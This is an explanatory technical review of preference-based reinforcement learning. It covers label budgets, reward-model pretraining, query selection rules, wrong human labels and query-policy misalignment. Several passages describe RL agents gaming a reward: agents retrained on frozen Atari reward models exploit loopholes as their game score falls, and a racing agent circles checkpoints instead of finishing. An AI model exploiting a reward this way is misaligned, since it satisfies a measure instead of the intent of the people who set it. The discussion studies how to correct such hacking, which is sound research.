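The comparison budgets are very different for manipulation. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open drawers and press buttons. PEBBLE matched SAC on all six and beat the baseline. The appendix to *PEBBLE* (2021) lists budgets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons for Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and 25,000 and 50,000 for Sweep Into and Drawer Open. The scripted teacher provided all the answers.

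At four seconds per answer, teaching one skill would take a person 2.8 hours with 2,500 answers and about 56 hours with 50,000, or seven eight-hour working days without a break. Lee and colleagues call the manipulation results an important step towards letting anyone, including non-experts, teach a robot, but the need for this many answers suggests otherwise.

Several features of these tasks may explain the difference. The team randomised the starting positions and goals, so the reward model had to cover many arrangements. Each clip lasted 10 steps, against 50 in the walking and running tasks, so each answer covered less behaviour. The tasks also come in stages. An arm has to reach a drawer handle before pulling it, and until it does, nobody can compare good pulls with bad ones. General exploration may not help much here, since an arm can reach many new positions without touching the drawer.

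### Learning from other tasks first

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, prepared the reward model instead of the policy for the same manipulation tasks. Labels about opening windows and drawers can probably teach a reward model much of what it needs for opening doors, such as the value of getting the gripper to the handle. If the model has already learned this, a person only has to provide labels for what is new about doors.

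A single reward model fitted to all the old labels together would run into contradictions, since a clip of a closing drawer is good in one task and bad in another. Hejna and Sadigh used a technique called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a short burst of further training can adapt to any one of the tasks. With ψ for the weights, D_i for the labels from old task i and L for the usual preference loss, each training update is

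$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\,\nabla_\psi\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

The expression inside the outer loss is a copy of the reward model after one training step on task i, with step size α. The program measures how well this adapted copy predicts the task's labels, adds up the losses over all N tasks, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total, with step size β. The starting model may predict labels poorly on every task, as long as it predicts them well after a little training.

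On the new task, people answer comparisons during training. After each batch, the program resets the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it again using all the answers so far. Hejna and Sadigh compared this method with a version that loaded the starting weights once and kept training from there. That version generally beat PEBBLE on the manipulation tasks but did worse than the full method. They argue that the resets matter because the labels keep changing as the policy improves, and MAML trains the starting weights for a short adaptation to a whole set of labels.

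Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum number of comparisons for each (2,500 where PEBBLE's maximum was 50,000). A scripted teacher supplied the answers, and each result covers five random seeds. The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks and matched SAC on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that few comparisons. On three of the tasks, Hejna and Sadigh halved the number of comparisons again with little loss in performance.

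On a running task, a reward model trained in advance on ten target speeds needed only about 100 comparisons to adapt to a new speed of 1.5 metres per second. PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000 comparisons.

The reduction in comparisons depends on 1.5 million earlier labels. The ten old tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A person taking four seconds per comparison would need about 1,670 hours to label them all. Hejna and Sadigh computed the labels from known rewards, on clips from policies that could already do the tasks. If people had to provide the labels, and each new task then needed 2,500 comparisons instead of 50,000, it would take about 32 new tasks to make up for the earlier labeling.

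That calculation makes the method look worse than it would be in practice, because nobody would collect the data that way. A company whose robots already perform many tasks has reward functions or working policies to draw on. Hejna and Sadigh point out that even without reward functions, a program can label comparisons for a task by marking clips from that task's policy as preferred over clips from other tasks' policies. The method still requires solving the earlier tasks, which a large laboratory may have already done but which may be prohibitive for someone teaching a robot its first skill.

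### Few-shot learning with people

Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method with people. Four users each trained two policies for Reacher, one with few-shot learning and one with PEBBLE, giving 48 answers for each policy. Few-shot learning did better for all four users. But its reward model had already learned from 48,000 scripted comparisons, 4,000 for each of 12 other target positions, which is 1,000 times the number of answers each user gave it.

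The method's performance began to fall when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from four users. Mistakes matter more when the label budget is small, because there are fewer other answers to outweigh them. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip hard questions, chose more of the pairs at random and left more training time between sessions, all of which helped to avoid unreliable answers.

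Their trials also offer some evidence on whether preparation makes clips easier to judge, which the PEBBLE experiments couldn't test. On the Meta-World tasks, users found the few-shot method's questions easier to answer than PEBBLE's. The prepared reward model sent the arm towards objects early on, so the clips probably looked more different from one another. There was no significant difference on Reacher, which has no objects to handle.

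Hejna and Sadigh also tested policies trained in simulation on a real robot arm. The policies trained with few-shot learning finished closer to the target than PEBBLE's on both tasks and at every target position. A reach counted as successful within 2.5 centimetres of the target and a push within 5, but the average errors were about 6 centimetres for reaching and between 5.6 and 19 for pushing. Some of this error may come from transferring the policies from simulation, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the learned rewards were.

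### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Most of the evidence for few-shot learning comes from new tasks that closely resemble the old ones. On Reacher, only the target position changed, and on the running task, only the speed changed. The Meta-World tests are harder because the arm has to handle objects in new ways, but the robot, its controls and the format of its observations stay the same. The formal set-up assumes all the tasks share the same states and actions, so a reward model prepared for an arm can't be used directly on a walking robot.

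Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task far outside the old ones, fitting a new reward model from scratch would work better than adapting the prepared one. They didn't test this, but they saw a mild version of the problem when people taught the arm to close a door. PEBBLE made progress because slamming the arm into the door is enough to shut it. The prepared reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, as it would in the earlier tasks, which got in the way of the simpler solution.

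Whether this is a fault depends on what the person wanted. Most people would rather have a robot use the handle, and may not think to mention it. But the model learned the preference for handles from the old tasks, not from the person answering, and a few dozen answers provide little evidence to override it. A prepared reward model therefore needs checking for preferences the user never asked for, especially if the method's main attraction is that it needs few answers.

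### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues first trained their Atari agents to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. They took the first clips for comparison from the resulting policy, so people (or, in most runs, a scripted teacher) began by judging something that looked like play. They also kept the expert's steps in the replay buffer throughout training and penalized the agent whenever it assigned a higher value to another action than to the one the expert took.

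The expert's recordings can also supply labels. In some runs, the program paired each clip from the first comparisons with a random clip from the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better, without asking anyone. Each comparison contains two clips, so a first batch of 500 yields another 1,000 labels, which are correct if the expert's clips really are better.

The team tested nine games with 6,800 labels and with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Demonstrations helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress at any budget, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. With demonstrations and automatic labels, the worst game at 3,400 labels did better than the median game at 6,800 without them. The team estimates that demonstrations typically halve the human time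 needed to reach a given performance.

On most of the other games, demonstrations made little difference, and on Enduro they did harm because the expert was a relatively poor player. Automatic labels, which always favour the expert, had a similar effect on Breakout. The expert never used the game's best-known trick, tunnelling through the wall to bounce the ball along the top, so the labels taught the reward model to prefer play without it. Human comparisons could in principle correct this, since people can recognise a good shot more easily than they can make one.

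Demonstrations require an expert's time and skill. They may not require much, because a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, gave a significant improvement. But someone has to be able to do the task through the agent's own controls. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that the method needs the demonstrator's actions as well as the video. A recording of a game console can include button presses, but a film of a person opening a drawer doesn't contain the motor commands a robot would need to do the same.

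Hejna and Sadigh found a related difficulty when they compared their method with one that learns from examples of success. For the running task, they gave the other method 200 example states in place of 200 comparisons. With examples from a policy that could already run, the agent learned more slowly and ended up worse than with comparisons. When they made the examples by changing the recorded speed in other states to the target, performance collapsed. The altered states had the right speed but not the joint positions of a running robot, which are hard for a person to specify.

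Demonstrations also did not make the learned reward safe to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three of the games where demonstrations had helped most, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose as their game score fell. The original agents had avoided lasting damage because the teacher could label bad behaviour as it appeared. McKinney and colleagues found something similar on HalfCheetah, where a reward model good enough for one policy failed to train another.

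### Learning what the environment allows

An agent can also prepare by learning from stored, unlabelled trajectories. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses this data to teach the agent where different behaviours lead before introducing any preferences. The agent never acts in the environment during training, so the method would suit, for example, a company with years of robot logs.

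The method builds on the successor measure. For a given starting point and policy, this is how much time the agent will spend at each later state and action, with time further in the future counting for less. Multiplying each of these times by the reward for that state and action and summing the results gives the value of the starting point, whatever the reward is. The agent can therefore work out long-term consequences, the slow part of reinforcement learning, before anyone specifies the task.

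The program learns two networks, F and B, whose outputs multiply together to approximate the successor measure. It also learns a family of policies indexed by a list of numbers, z, with each z standing for a different task. Choosing a task then means choosing z. If the reward were known, z would be the average of B(s, a) times the reward over the stored data. When only preferences are available, the program averages B over the steps of each segment to get b_A and b_B, and uses

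$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp(z\cdot b_A)}{\exp(z\cdot b_A)+\exp(z\cdot b_B)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with z · b in place of the segment's total reward. The program looks for the z that best fits the answers. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. z typically has a few hundred entries, far fewer than the number of weights in a reward network.

Choosing z mathematically amounts to choosing a reward that is a weighted sum of the features in B, although the paper describes this as doing without a reward model. The same assumption let Akrour's team succeed with about 15 answers in 2012, but here a program learns the features from data instead of a person writing them by hand. More answers won't help if no weighted sum of the features can represent what people want.

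The paper reports better results than earlier methods for stored data on locomotion, navigation and manipulation, and says it matches or beats them with substantially fewer labels. It also shows why a small reward network might do worse. In two Walker tasks, an ordinary reward model fitted to the preferences gave predictions bunched in the middle of the range of true rewards. Computing z with that model led to much lower returns than computing it with the true reward.

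In practice, the best z for the frozen networks often lay far from the averages b_A and b_B of the labelled segments, because the networks had been trained for tasks in general rather than this one. The full method therefore adjusts F and B along with z, which improves the fit but loses the guarantee of convexity. It needs fewer human labels, but in exchange it needs computing and, above all, stored data. That data has to include something close to the behaviour people want, since the agent can't explore to find it.

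### Repairing a reward that someone has written

Sometimes a person can write a reward that is mostly right. The Walker reward produced an agent that walked, after all, just on one leg. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a reward and use preferences to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

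Here r_proxy is the hand-written reward and g is a neural network that starts at zero. If the hand-written reward is wrong at only a few steps, g has much less to learn than a reward model trained from scratch.

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current corrected reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older controller. The questions therefore focus on behaviour that the current reward encourages. If the agent has learned to exploit a loophole in the reward, its trajectories will show this, and people can choose the reference policy's behaviour instead.

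In a racing game, the hand-written reward might give points for passing checkpoints. An agent that circles through the same checkpoints may then collect 10 points while one that finishes the race gets 6. If a person prefers the finisher, the method could correct the ranking by raising the finisher's total or lowering the circler's. Raising the finisher's total might make unrelated steps look valuable, so the method penalizes changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, which steers the correction towards lowering the reward for circling. Another penalty discourages changing the rewards of pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly.

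Both penalties assume that hand-written rewards mostly err by being too high, and that a correct ranking means correct rewards. The second assumption is shaky because a reward can rank pairs correctly for the wrong reasons, as the Reacher model did with almost every pair. The program reduces the penalties over successive rounds so that later answers can override them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method matched or beat all the alternatives on a set of tasks known for reward hacking, with substantially fewer preferences than learning from scratch. Adding a correction and fitting it with the standard preference loss worked much less well, so the choice of trajectories and the penalties seem to matter. But the program drew the answers at random from a Bradley-Terry model, the same model the method assumes, and real people may not fit it.

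The comparisons also cover whole trajectories, which take people longer to judge than short clips, so fewer comparisons may not save time. The method needs a person who can write a reasonable reward, a reference policy, and enough computing to retrain the agent in every round. A team that has already spent weeks tuning a reward by hand can meet these requirements most easily, and would also benefit most from a method for correcting that reward.

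### Planning without any earlier data

There may be no stored trajectories, other tasks or hand-written rewards to prepare the agent with. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with an agent that starts without data, demonstrations or a prepared reward model. The agent learns a model of its environment as it goes along and uses computation to decide where to explore.

It learns several copies each of a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, a reward model and a value model. Before each action, it imagines many possible futures and gives each one the score

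$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, q̂ is the predicted value after the H imagined steps, and the σ terms measure uncertainty in the reward, dynamics and value models. The λ weights, which the program adjusts during training, set how much the agent values uncertainty. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again.

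PEBBLE's exploration phase seeks out new states without preferring some over others, and it ends before the first question. UBP2 keeps exploring while labels remain, and favours states where the predicted reward is high or the models' predictions are uncertain. A robot arm should therefore spend less time moving through empty space once a few answers have shown that drawers matter. When the label budget runs out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy, which is much faster to run.

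On Meta-World, with a scripted teacher, UBP2 succeeded earlier than the other methods on most tasks. Nabail and colleagues describe this mainly as sample efficiency, meaning how much experience the agent needs in the environment. Succeeding earlier under a fixed label budget is useful, but it isn't the same as needing fewer human answers. Because the teacher was scripted, these results also can't show whether people would find the resulting clips easy to compare.

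The extra computing is considerable because every action in the labelling phase requires a search through imagined futures using several sets of networks. The method may also be less safe. Nabail and colleagues motivate their work with environments where mistakes are expensive or dangerous, yet the score gives the agent a bonus for entering situations it doesn't understand. Other researchers have used the same kind of uncertainty to keep agents away from such situations. In simulation, the bonus only adds computing time, but on a physical robot it could also lead to broken equipment, offsetting some of the benefit of needing fewer labels.

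## Asking about uncertain pairs, and the effect of wrong answers

UBP2 sends the agent towards situations where its models' predictions are uncertain. A less demanding option is to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and choose which of its clips people compare. The 2017 system showed people the pairs on which its reward networks' predictions differed, but choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks. *B-Pref*, whose team includes all three PEBBLE authors, later compared several selection rules on one task and also tested teachers who get some answers wrong. Its benchmark has two walking robots, Walker and Quadruped, and two tasks for a robot arm, Button Press and Sweep Into.

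### Rules for choosing a pair

Uniform choice draws pairs of segments at random from the agent's stored experience. The other rules start with a larger random batch of candidate pairs and keep some of them.

The disagreement rule is the one from 2017, which keeps the pairs on which the reward models' predictions vary most. The entropy rule uses a single model's probability p that the teacher will prefer segment A, and keeps the pairs with the highest value of

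$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, so the rule favours pairs for which the model's predicted probability is close to 0.5.

The example from 2017 shows how the two rules differ. Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair (the "split" pair) and all predict 0.5 for another (the "even" pair). The variance of the split pair is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3, or 0.107, and the variance of the even pair is zero, so the disagreement rule picks the split pair. The entropy rule never ranks the split pair higher. The even pair has an entropy of one bit under every model, while the split pair has one bit under the model that predicts 0.5 and 0.47 bits under each of the others. Averaging the three predictions first would give both pairs one bit.

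Information theory suggests that this is a weakness. If one of the three models is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer to the split pair is uncertain by one bit, since the average prediction is 0.5. Knowing which model was right would reduce that uncertainty to an average of (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3, or 0.65 bits. The answer should therefore provide an average of 0.35 bits of information about which model is right, while the answer to the even pair should provide none.

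But three models can all predict 0.5 because they were trained on too little relevant data. If none of their labels involved a robot on its back, a human comparison of two such clips could improve all three, but disagreement among only three models will often fail to identify the pair as useful. So the argument for choosing pairs by disagreement rather than entropy is weaker in practice than in the example.

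The coverage rule does not use the predictions. It joins the states of both segments in each candidate pair into one list of numbers, measures the distances between pairs, and chooses a set that leaves no candidate far from the nearest chosen pair. This should avoid asking about many nearly identical pairs. The hybrid rules shortlist uncertain pairs, then spread their choices across the shortlist.

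### Results on Quadruped

The team trained PEBBLE on Quadruped with each rule, using 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons and ten runs per setting. Disagreement and entropy both did better than the other rules, including the hybrids. Coverage did no better than uniform choice and slowed the program down. This may be because distance between raw states has little to do with performance on the task, since two clips can differ in every joint angle and still show equally bad walking.

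The team also tested the rules with a teacher that calls a tie when two segments are about equally good. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than coverage or uniform choice, but the agents trained with the uncertainty rules still earned the highest returns.

A tie can teach the reward models a lot. If the teacher calls the split pair a tie, the loss is 1.20 for the models that predicted 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 for the model that predicted 0.5, which is the lowest loss a tie allows. Training then moves the first two models' predictions towards 0.5. By comparison, a clear preference that every model predicted at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 and barely changes the models.

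The timing of the questions mattered less than the choice of pairs. The team compared a steady schedule with one that began with batches twice as large and tapered off, as in 2017, and one that began with batches half as large and grew. With the same total number of perfect answers, neither alternative helped much on most tasks. This doesn't contradict the endless Pong rallies, which arose when the 2017 team gathered every label before training, because under all three later schedules labeling continued as the policy improved.

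### How far the advantage extends

In the original PEBBLE experiments, too, careful selection helped on Quadruped but not on the easier robots. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) used the disagreement rule throughout because it most reliably produced the best policies, though that judgement may be based partly on the benchmark's own results.

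More recent evidence is less favourable. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents for two scripted teachers with conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy, and fitted a separate reward model to each teacher's labels. On a version of Cheetah, the entropy rule chose from ten times as many candidates as it needed and consistently beat uniform choice, but only by a small margin.

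Segment length made more difference. With 300 comparisons per teacher, agents that learned from short segments improved faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while agents that learned from 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget of comparisons, how much behaviour each comparison shows matters more than which segments are chosen. As with the 2017 clips, the conclusion could differ if the budget were measured in viewing time.

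Their set-up may also have understated how much selecting questions can help. Every question used clips that the agent had recorded while exploring, before it learned anything about the task. The collection had no clips of skilled running, so no selection rule could have chosen informative ones.

### Six ways of answering

The perfect teacher in the benchmark is the ordinary scripted teacher. The other five each change one thing.

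The random teacher draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, using the true reward. If two segments have total rewards of 30 and 29, it picks the better one 73% of the time. If the totals are 30 and 25, it does so more than 99% of the time, so nearly all of its errors are on close pairs. The mistaken teacher flips 10% of its answers, however close the pair is.

The skipping and tying teachers use thresholds that rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns a reward of 600 per 1,000-step episode, it earns 30 on average in a 50-step segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. The skipping teacher drops pairs in which both segments have a total reward below 3, and the tying teacher calls a tie when the two totals differ by less than 3.

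The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight. It can therefore prefer a segment in which the robot stumbles early but finishes well to one in which the robot walks well until it trips at the end.

On Quadruped, skipping and ties produced better agents than perfect answers did, although perfect answers appear to provide more information. A perfect teacher has to name a winner even when the totals are 30.00 and 29.99, and the loss treats that label as just as certain as one for a gap of 20. The reward model then learns to separate clips that are effectively equivalent. The "can't tell" button and the tie option in the 2017 interface may therefore have helped the reward model as well as making the contractors more comfortable.

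### What wrong answers cost

PEBBLE and the team's version of the 2017 method did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but both often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers. Flipping one answer in ten was enough to cause this, and the four human users in Hejna and Sadigh's study gave some reason to expect people to make errors at least that often.

Information theory gives a rough idea of why a 10% error rate is so harmful. If a teacher flips each answer with probability e, an answer carries at most 1 − H(e) bits. At a 10% error rate, the limit is 0.53 bits, so 1,000 labels carry no more information than about 530 correct ones could. That number falls to 280 at 20% errors and to 29 at 40%.

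By this reckoning, a 10% error rate costs about as much as losing half the labels. Metcalf and colleagues measured what a smaller budget does to PEBBLE when every answer is correct. They express the agent's return as a share of what it earns when trained on the true reward, averaged over the whole of training:

| Task | Labels | Share of true-reward performance |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 / 100 / 50 | 74% / 34% / 21% |
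| Quadruped | 500 / 100 / 50 | 56% / 38% / 38% |
| Cheetah | 500 / 100 / 50 | 86% / 40% / 35% |
| Button Press | 10,000 / 5,000 / 2,500 | 66% / 48% / 37% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 / 5,000 / 2,500 | 28% / 17% / 15% |

Halving the labels on Button Press from 10,000 to 5,000 led to a drop of 18 percentage points. This is only loosely comparable to the effect of wrong answers, because a wrong label misleads the reward model rather than just giving it less information.

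### Why a small budget makes mistakes worse

Suppose a reward model has to learn whether dragging a leg is bad, and the teacher flips 10% of its answers at random. If only one comparison addresses this, the model has a 10% chance of learning the wrong answer. With three comparisons, the chance that most are wrong is 2.8%, and with nine it is 0.09%. A method that uses one-ninth as many labels may therefore raise the chance of error from 0.09% to 10%.

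Choosing uncertain pairs can increase the share of wrong answers. As the reward model improves, the pairs it is unsure about are increasingly pairs whose true totals are close, and people find those hard to judge. The random teacher, for example, is right 95% of the time when the true totals differ by 3, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. A rule that replaces the easier pairs with the harder ones therefore raises the error rate from 5% to 45%. The mistaken teacher makes the same share of errors whatever the program asks, so this kind of selection doesn't raise its error rate.

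Random questions may still not be better, for two reasons. First, a wrong answer about two nearly equal clips does less damage than one that prefers a fall to a good stride. Second, the disagreement rule avoids some of the wrong answers, because models can disagree strongly about a pair that a person finds easy. A robot that rolls along the floor in a new way might score 0.9 with one model and 0.1 with another, while anyone watching can see that it isn't walking.

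Adikari and colleagues report more tolerance of errors. On Cheetah, their agents still did reasonably well with up to 15% of the labels flipped, while a competing method's returns fell. In a separate test, 260 correct labels per teacher, compared with the default of 3,900, were enough for adequate policies. The researchers varied the errors and the budget separately, so neither test shows what happens with 260 labels when 15% of them are wrong.

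In another experiment, two people acted as teachers. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, and their answers produced recognisably different gaits. However, both had co-written the paper, and there was no true reward to check their answers against, so their mistakes could not be counted.

A reward model can depend less on each label if it also learns from unlabelled experience. Metcalf and colleagues trained part of the reward network to predict the state that would follow each action, using every step the agent had taken. They then used the labels to train a linear layer that turned what the network had learned into a reward. With 50 correct labels, this raised PEBBLE's share from 21% to 62–66% on Walker and from 38% to 65–83% on Quadruped, depending on the version.

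They report an especially large benefit for teachers who gave wrong answers. The benefit was smaller for the robot arm. With 10,000 labels, the share on Sweep Into rose from 28% to 47%, but Button Press didn't improve, and one of the two versions failed on both tasks. A network that has learned which clips lead to similar outcomes can presumably apply a correct label to many more steps, so there are more correct labels to counter a single wrong one.

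### Does label smoothing help?

Another proposed remedy, label smoothing, treats every label as slightly uncertain by replacing the 1 for the preferred segment and the 0 for the other with, say, 0.95 and 0.05. *B-Pref* tested these values with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 comparisons and the mistaken teacher, and found marginal gains. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes smoothing one of the two main parts of its method, SEER, and reports that it improved performance.

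Bai and colleagues used smoothing to prevent overfitting to correct labels. In SEER's live-training experiments, a scripted teacher gave between 100 and 4,000 answers, all of which agreed with the true reward. The benchmark team instead wanted smoothing to compensate for wrong labels.

With an ordinary label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two segments' reward totals grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. With a label of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, so training stops pushing them apart at that point. This should help most when there are few labels and they never contradict one another.

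Random mistakes already have an effect similar to smoothing. If a teacher flips 10% of its answers on similar pairs, the average label for the better segment is 0.9, and the reward gap that best fits the labels is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Smoothing lowers the average label to 0.86 and the gap to 1.8. It doesn't change the reward model's ranking, and each wrong label still favors the worse segment. I think this largely reconciles the two results, though neither group tested the explanation.

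The evidence for smoothing by itself is also limited. Bai and colleagues varied its strength within the full method, which also keeps the policy close to actions that the stored experience supports. Some smoothing helped, too much was harmful, and harder tasks needed less. Their main result, 96% of the best performance on Cheetah with 100 labels, comes from the full method.

They also tested SEER on stored data, using human labels collected for the Preference Transformer study. SEER averaged 58.7 on four maze tasks, against 49.4 for the Preference Transformer, and 91.5 on four locomotion tasks, against 83.7. On four manipulation tasks it averaged 77.0, below another method's 79.3. The results are encouraging because the labels presumably contain mistakes, but the results can't show how much of the improvement came from smoothing.

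The benchmark team describes its smoothing as following the 2017 system, but the formulas differ. Smoothing changes the label, whereas Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model's prediction to allow for random answers. Suppose the reward model gives segment A a 99% chance and the teacher mistakenly picks B. The loss is 4.6 without any adjustment, 4.4 with smoothing, and 2.8 with the 2017 formula. As the model becomes more confident in A, the smoothed loss keeps growing, while the 2017 loss can never exceed 3.0. Under the 2017 formula, a label that contradicts everything else the model has learned can therefore have little effect on it. The disappointing result on Walker provides little evidence about how well that formula works.

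### When the errors follow a pattern

Researchers have also tried to find and remove wrong labels, as in RIME. *TREND* (2025) uses a few expert demonstrations and three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another. It is designed for vision-language models' labels, up to 40% of which may be wrong.

Filtering out wrong labels by their loss works best when the reward model is confident. If the model gives segment A a 98% chance of being preferred, a correct label has a loss of 0.02 and a flipped one has a loss of 3.9. At 55%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, so a wrong label is hard to tell from a right one. A program that selects uncertain pairs therefore collects more of the errors that are hardest to catch.

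In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME against mistakes of this kind. Their scripted teachers made more errors when two clips were similar, when the robot's joint torques differed greatly in size, or when the reward model predicted nearly equal total rewards. In the experiments, simulated robots were trained to walk, run and handle objects with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong.

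In some of these settings, RIME did much worse than it does with purely random errors, and in most of them, a method with no filter did better than RIME. But on Walker, RIME did better with the errors tied to torque than with random ones, and its advantage grew with the error rate. Li and colleagues couldn't check whether TREND does better because its code wasn't public.

Their most adversarial teacher may be wrong more often than a person would be on uncertain pairs. It flips every label in the most uncertain share of the pairs, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time. But a person with a consistent bias could do as much harm, because extra answers from the same person would only repeat the mistake.

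In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) learn a summary of what the preferred segments have in common and reward behaviour for resembling it, without judging individual labels. A few wrong labels should change the summary only slightly. On stored data with various error rates, they report steadier performance than competing methods and rewards that correlated better with the true ones. But if people keep preferring segments for the wrong reason, that reason becomes part of the summary.

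Wrong labels may be limiting progress on the simulated hand that manipulates a pen, where more than half of the human labels contradicted the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes a follow-up test that added random errors to the labels for four Quadruped tasks. As the error rate approached 50%, every preference-based method got worse, and the new method lost much of its lead. The paper concludes that the quality of the human labels is the main obstacle on the pen tasks. The test supports this only in part, because some of the errors in the pen labels are probably systematic rather than random. A reward model can learn a systematic error, and more of the same labels would make it learn the error more accurately.

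## Asking about what the agent does now

A correct answer can also do little to help the agent if it concerns behaviour that the agent no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this often happens when a program picks questions to improve the reward model as a whole. They imagine a robot that is learning to pick up blocks. The program asks about harming people because the reward model's predictions are least certain there. The person's answer is correct and important, but it doesn't help the robot learn to grip a block.

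Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment and offer it as a reason why selecting uncertain pairs often does little better than choosing at random. The 2017 system largely avoided the problem because it drew its pairs from the agent's latest behaviour. PEBBLE stores old experience and can draw pairs from it. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, it chose from the last 100 trajectories. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, it requested comparisons every 20 episodes, so a clip could be five rounds old when it was judged.

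### Eight questions in a square

In Hu and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent had to cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving up to one unit in each direction per step. A scripted teacher compared five-step segments by their distance from the goal and answered only eight questions, one at a time. They ran PEBBLE with three rules for selecting segments: random choice, ensemble disagreement, and random choice among recently collected segments.

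They then plotted the chosen segments over the places the current policy visited. Under the first two rules, most segments fell outside that area. This is expected with disagreement, since reward networks tend to differ most where they have no labels, including places the agent no longer visits. The agent trained on comparisons of recent segments learned to reach the goal much faster. Its learned reward didn't match the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly.

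Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on Walker and Cheetah. They calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in each queried segment, and the likelihood was low for the segments PEBBLE selected. When they changed the selection rule, both the likelihood and the agent's return rose considerably. This is better evidence than the square because the tasks are harder and nothing else in the method changed.

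### Two changes to PEBBLE

Query-policy alignment (QPA) picks clips to compare at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It doesn't need to measure uncertainty, so it uses one reward network instead of PEBBLE's three. In the benchmark's code, the change is mostly a smaller pool to pick clips from.

QPA's other change is to how it trains the policy. PEBBLE samples uniformly from the whole replay buffer. After 200,000 steps, the last ten episodes of 1,000 steps make up only 5% of the buffer, so little of the value network's training covers the behaviour that the teacher has just judged. QPA takes half of each training batch from the recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer, which raises the share of recent steps in this example to 52.5%. When the labels run out, QPA goes back to uniform sampling.

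### The error bound

An appendix gives a short mathematical argument for the two changes. Let d^π be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy π produces, and measure every error as an average over that distribution. The argument assumes that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward r, and that the value network's estimate, Q̂, is within α of the policy's exact value under the learned reward. It then follows that

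$$\lVert Q_r^{\pi}-\hat Q\rVert_{d^\pi}\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

where Q_r^π is the policy's value under the true reward and γ is the discount. The first term arises because the reward can be wrong at every future step, which gives ε + γε + γ²ε and so on. With γ at 0.99, the reward error counts a hundredfold. If ε is 0.02 and α is 0.5, the value estimate is off by at most 2.5 on average. Asking about recent behaviour should reduce ε, and training on recent steps should reduce α.

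The bound doesn't include errors in states the policy never visits. Hu and colleagues present it as an aid to intuition, and it has gaps. The proof also needs the distribution of visited states to stay the same after each step. That is roughly true of a robot that walks for a long time, but not of a short trip from a start to a goal. The bound also depends on the reward's absolute level, which comparisons can't determine. Adding five to every reward could add 500 to the bound without changing the agent's behaviour.

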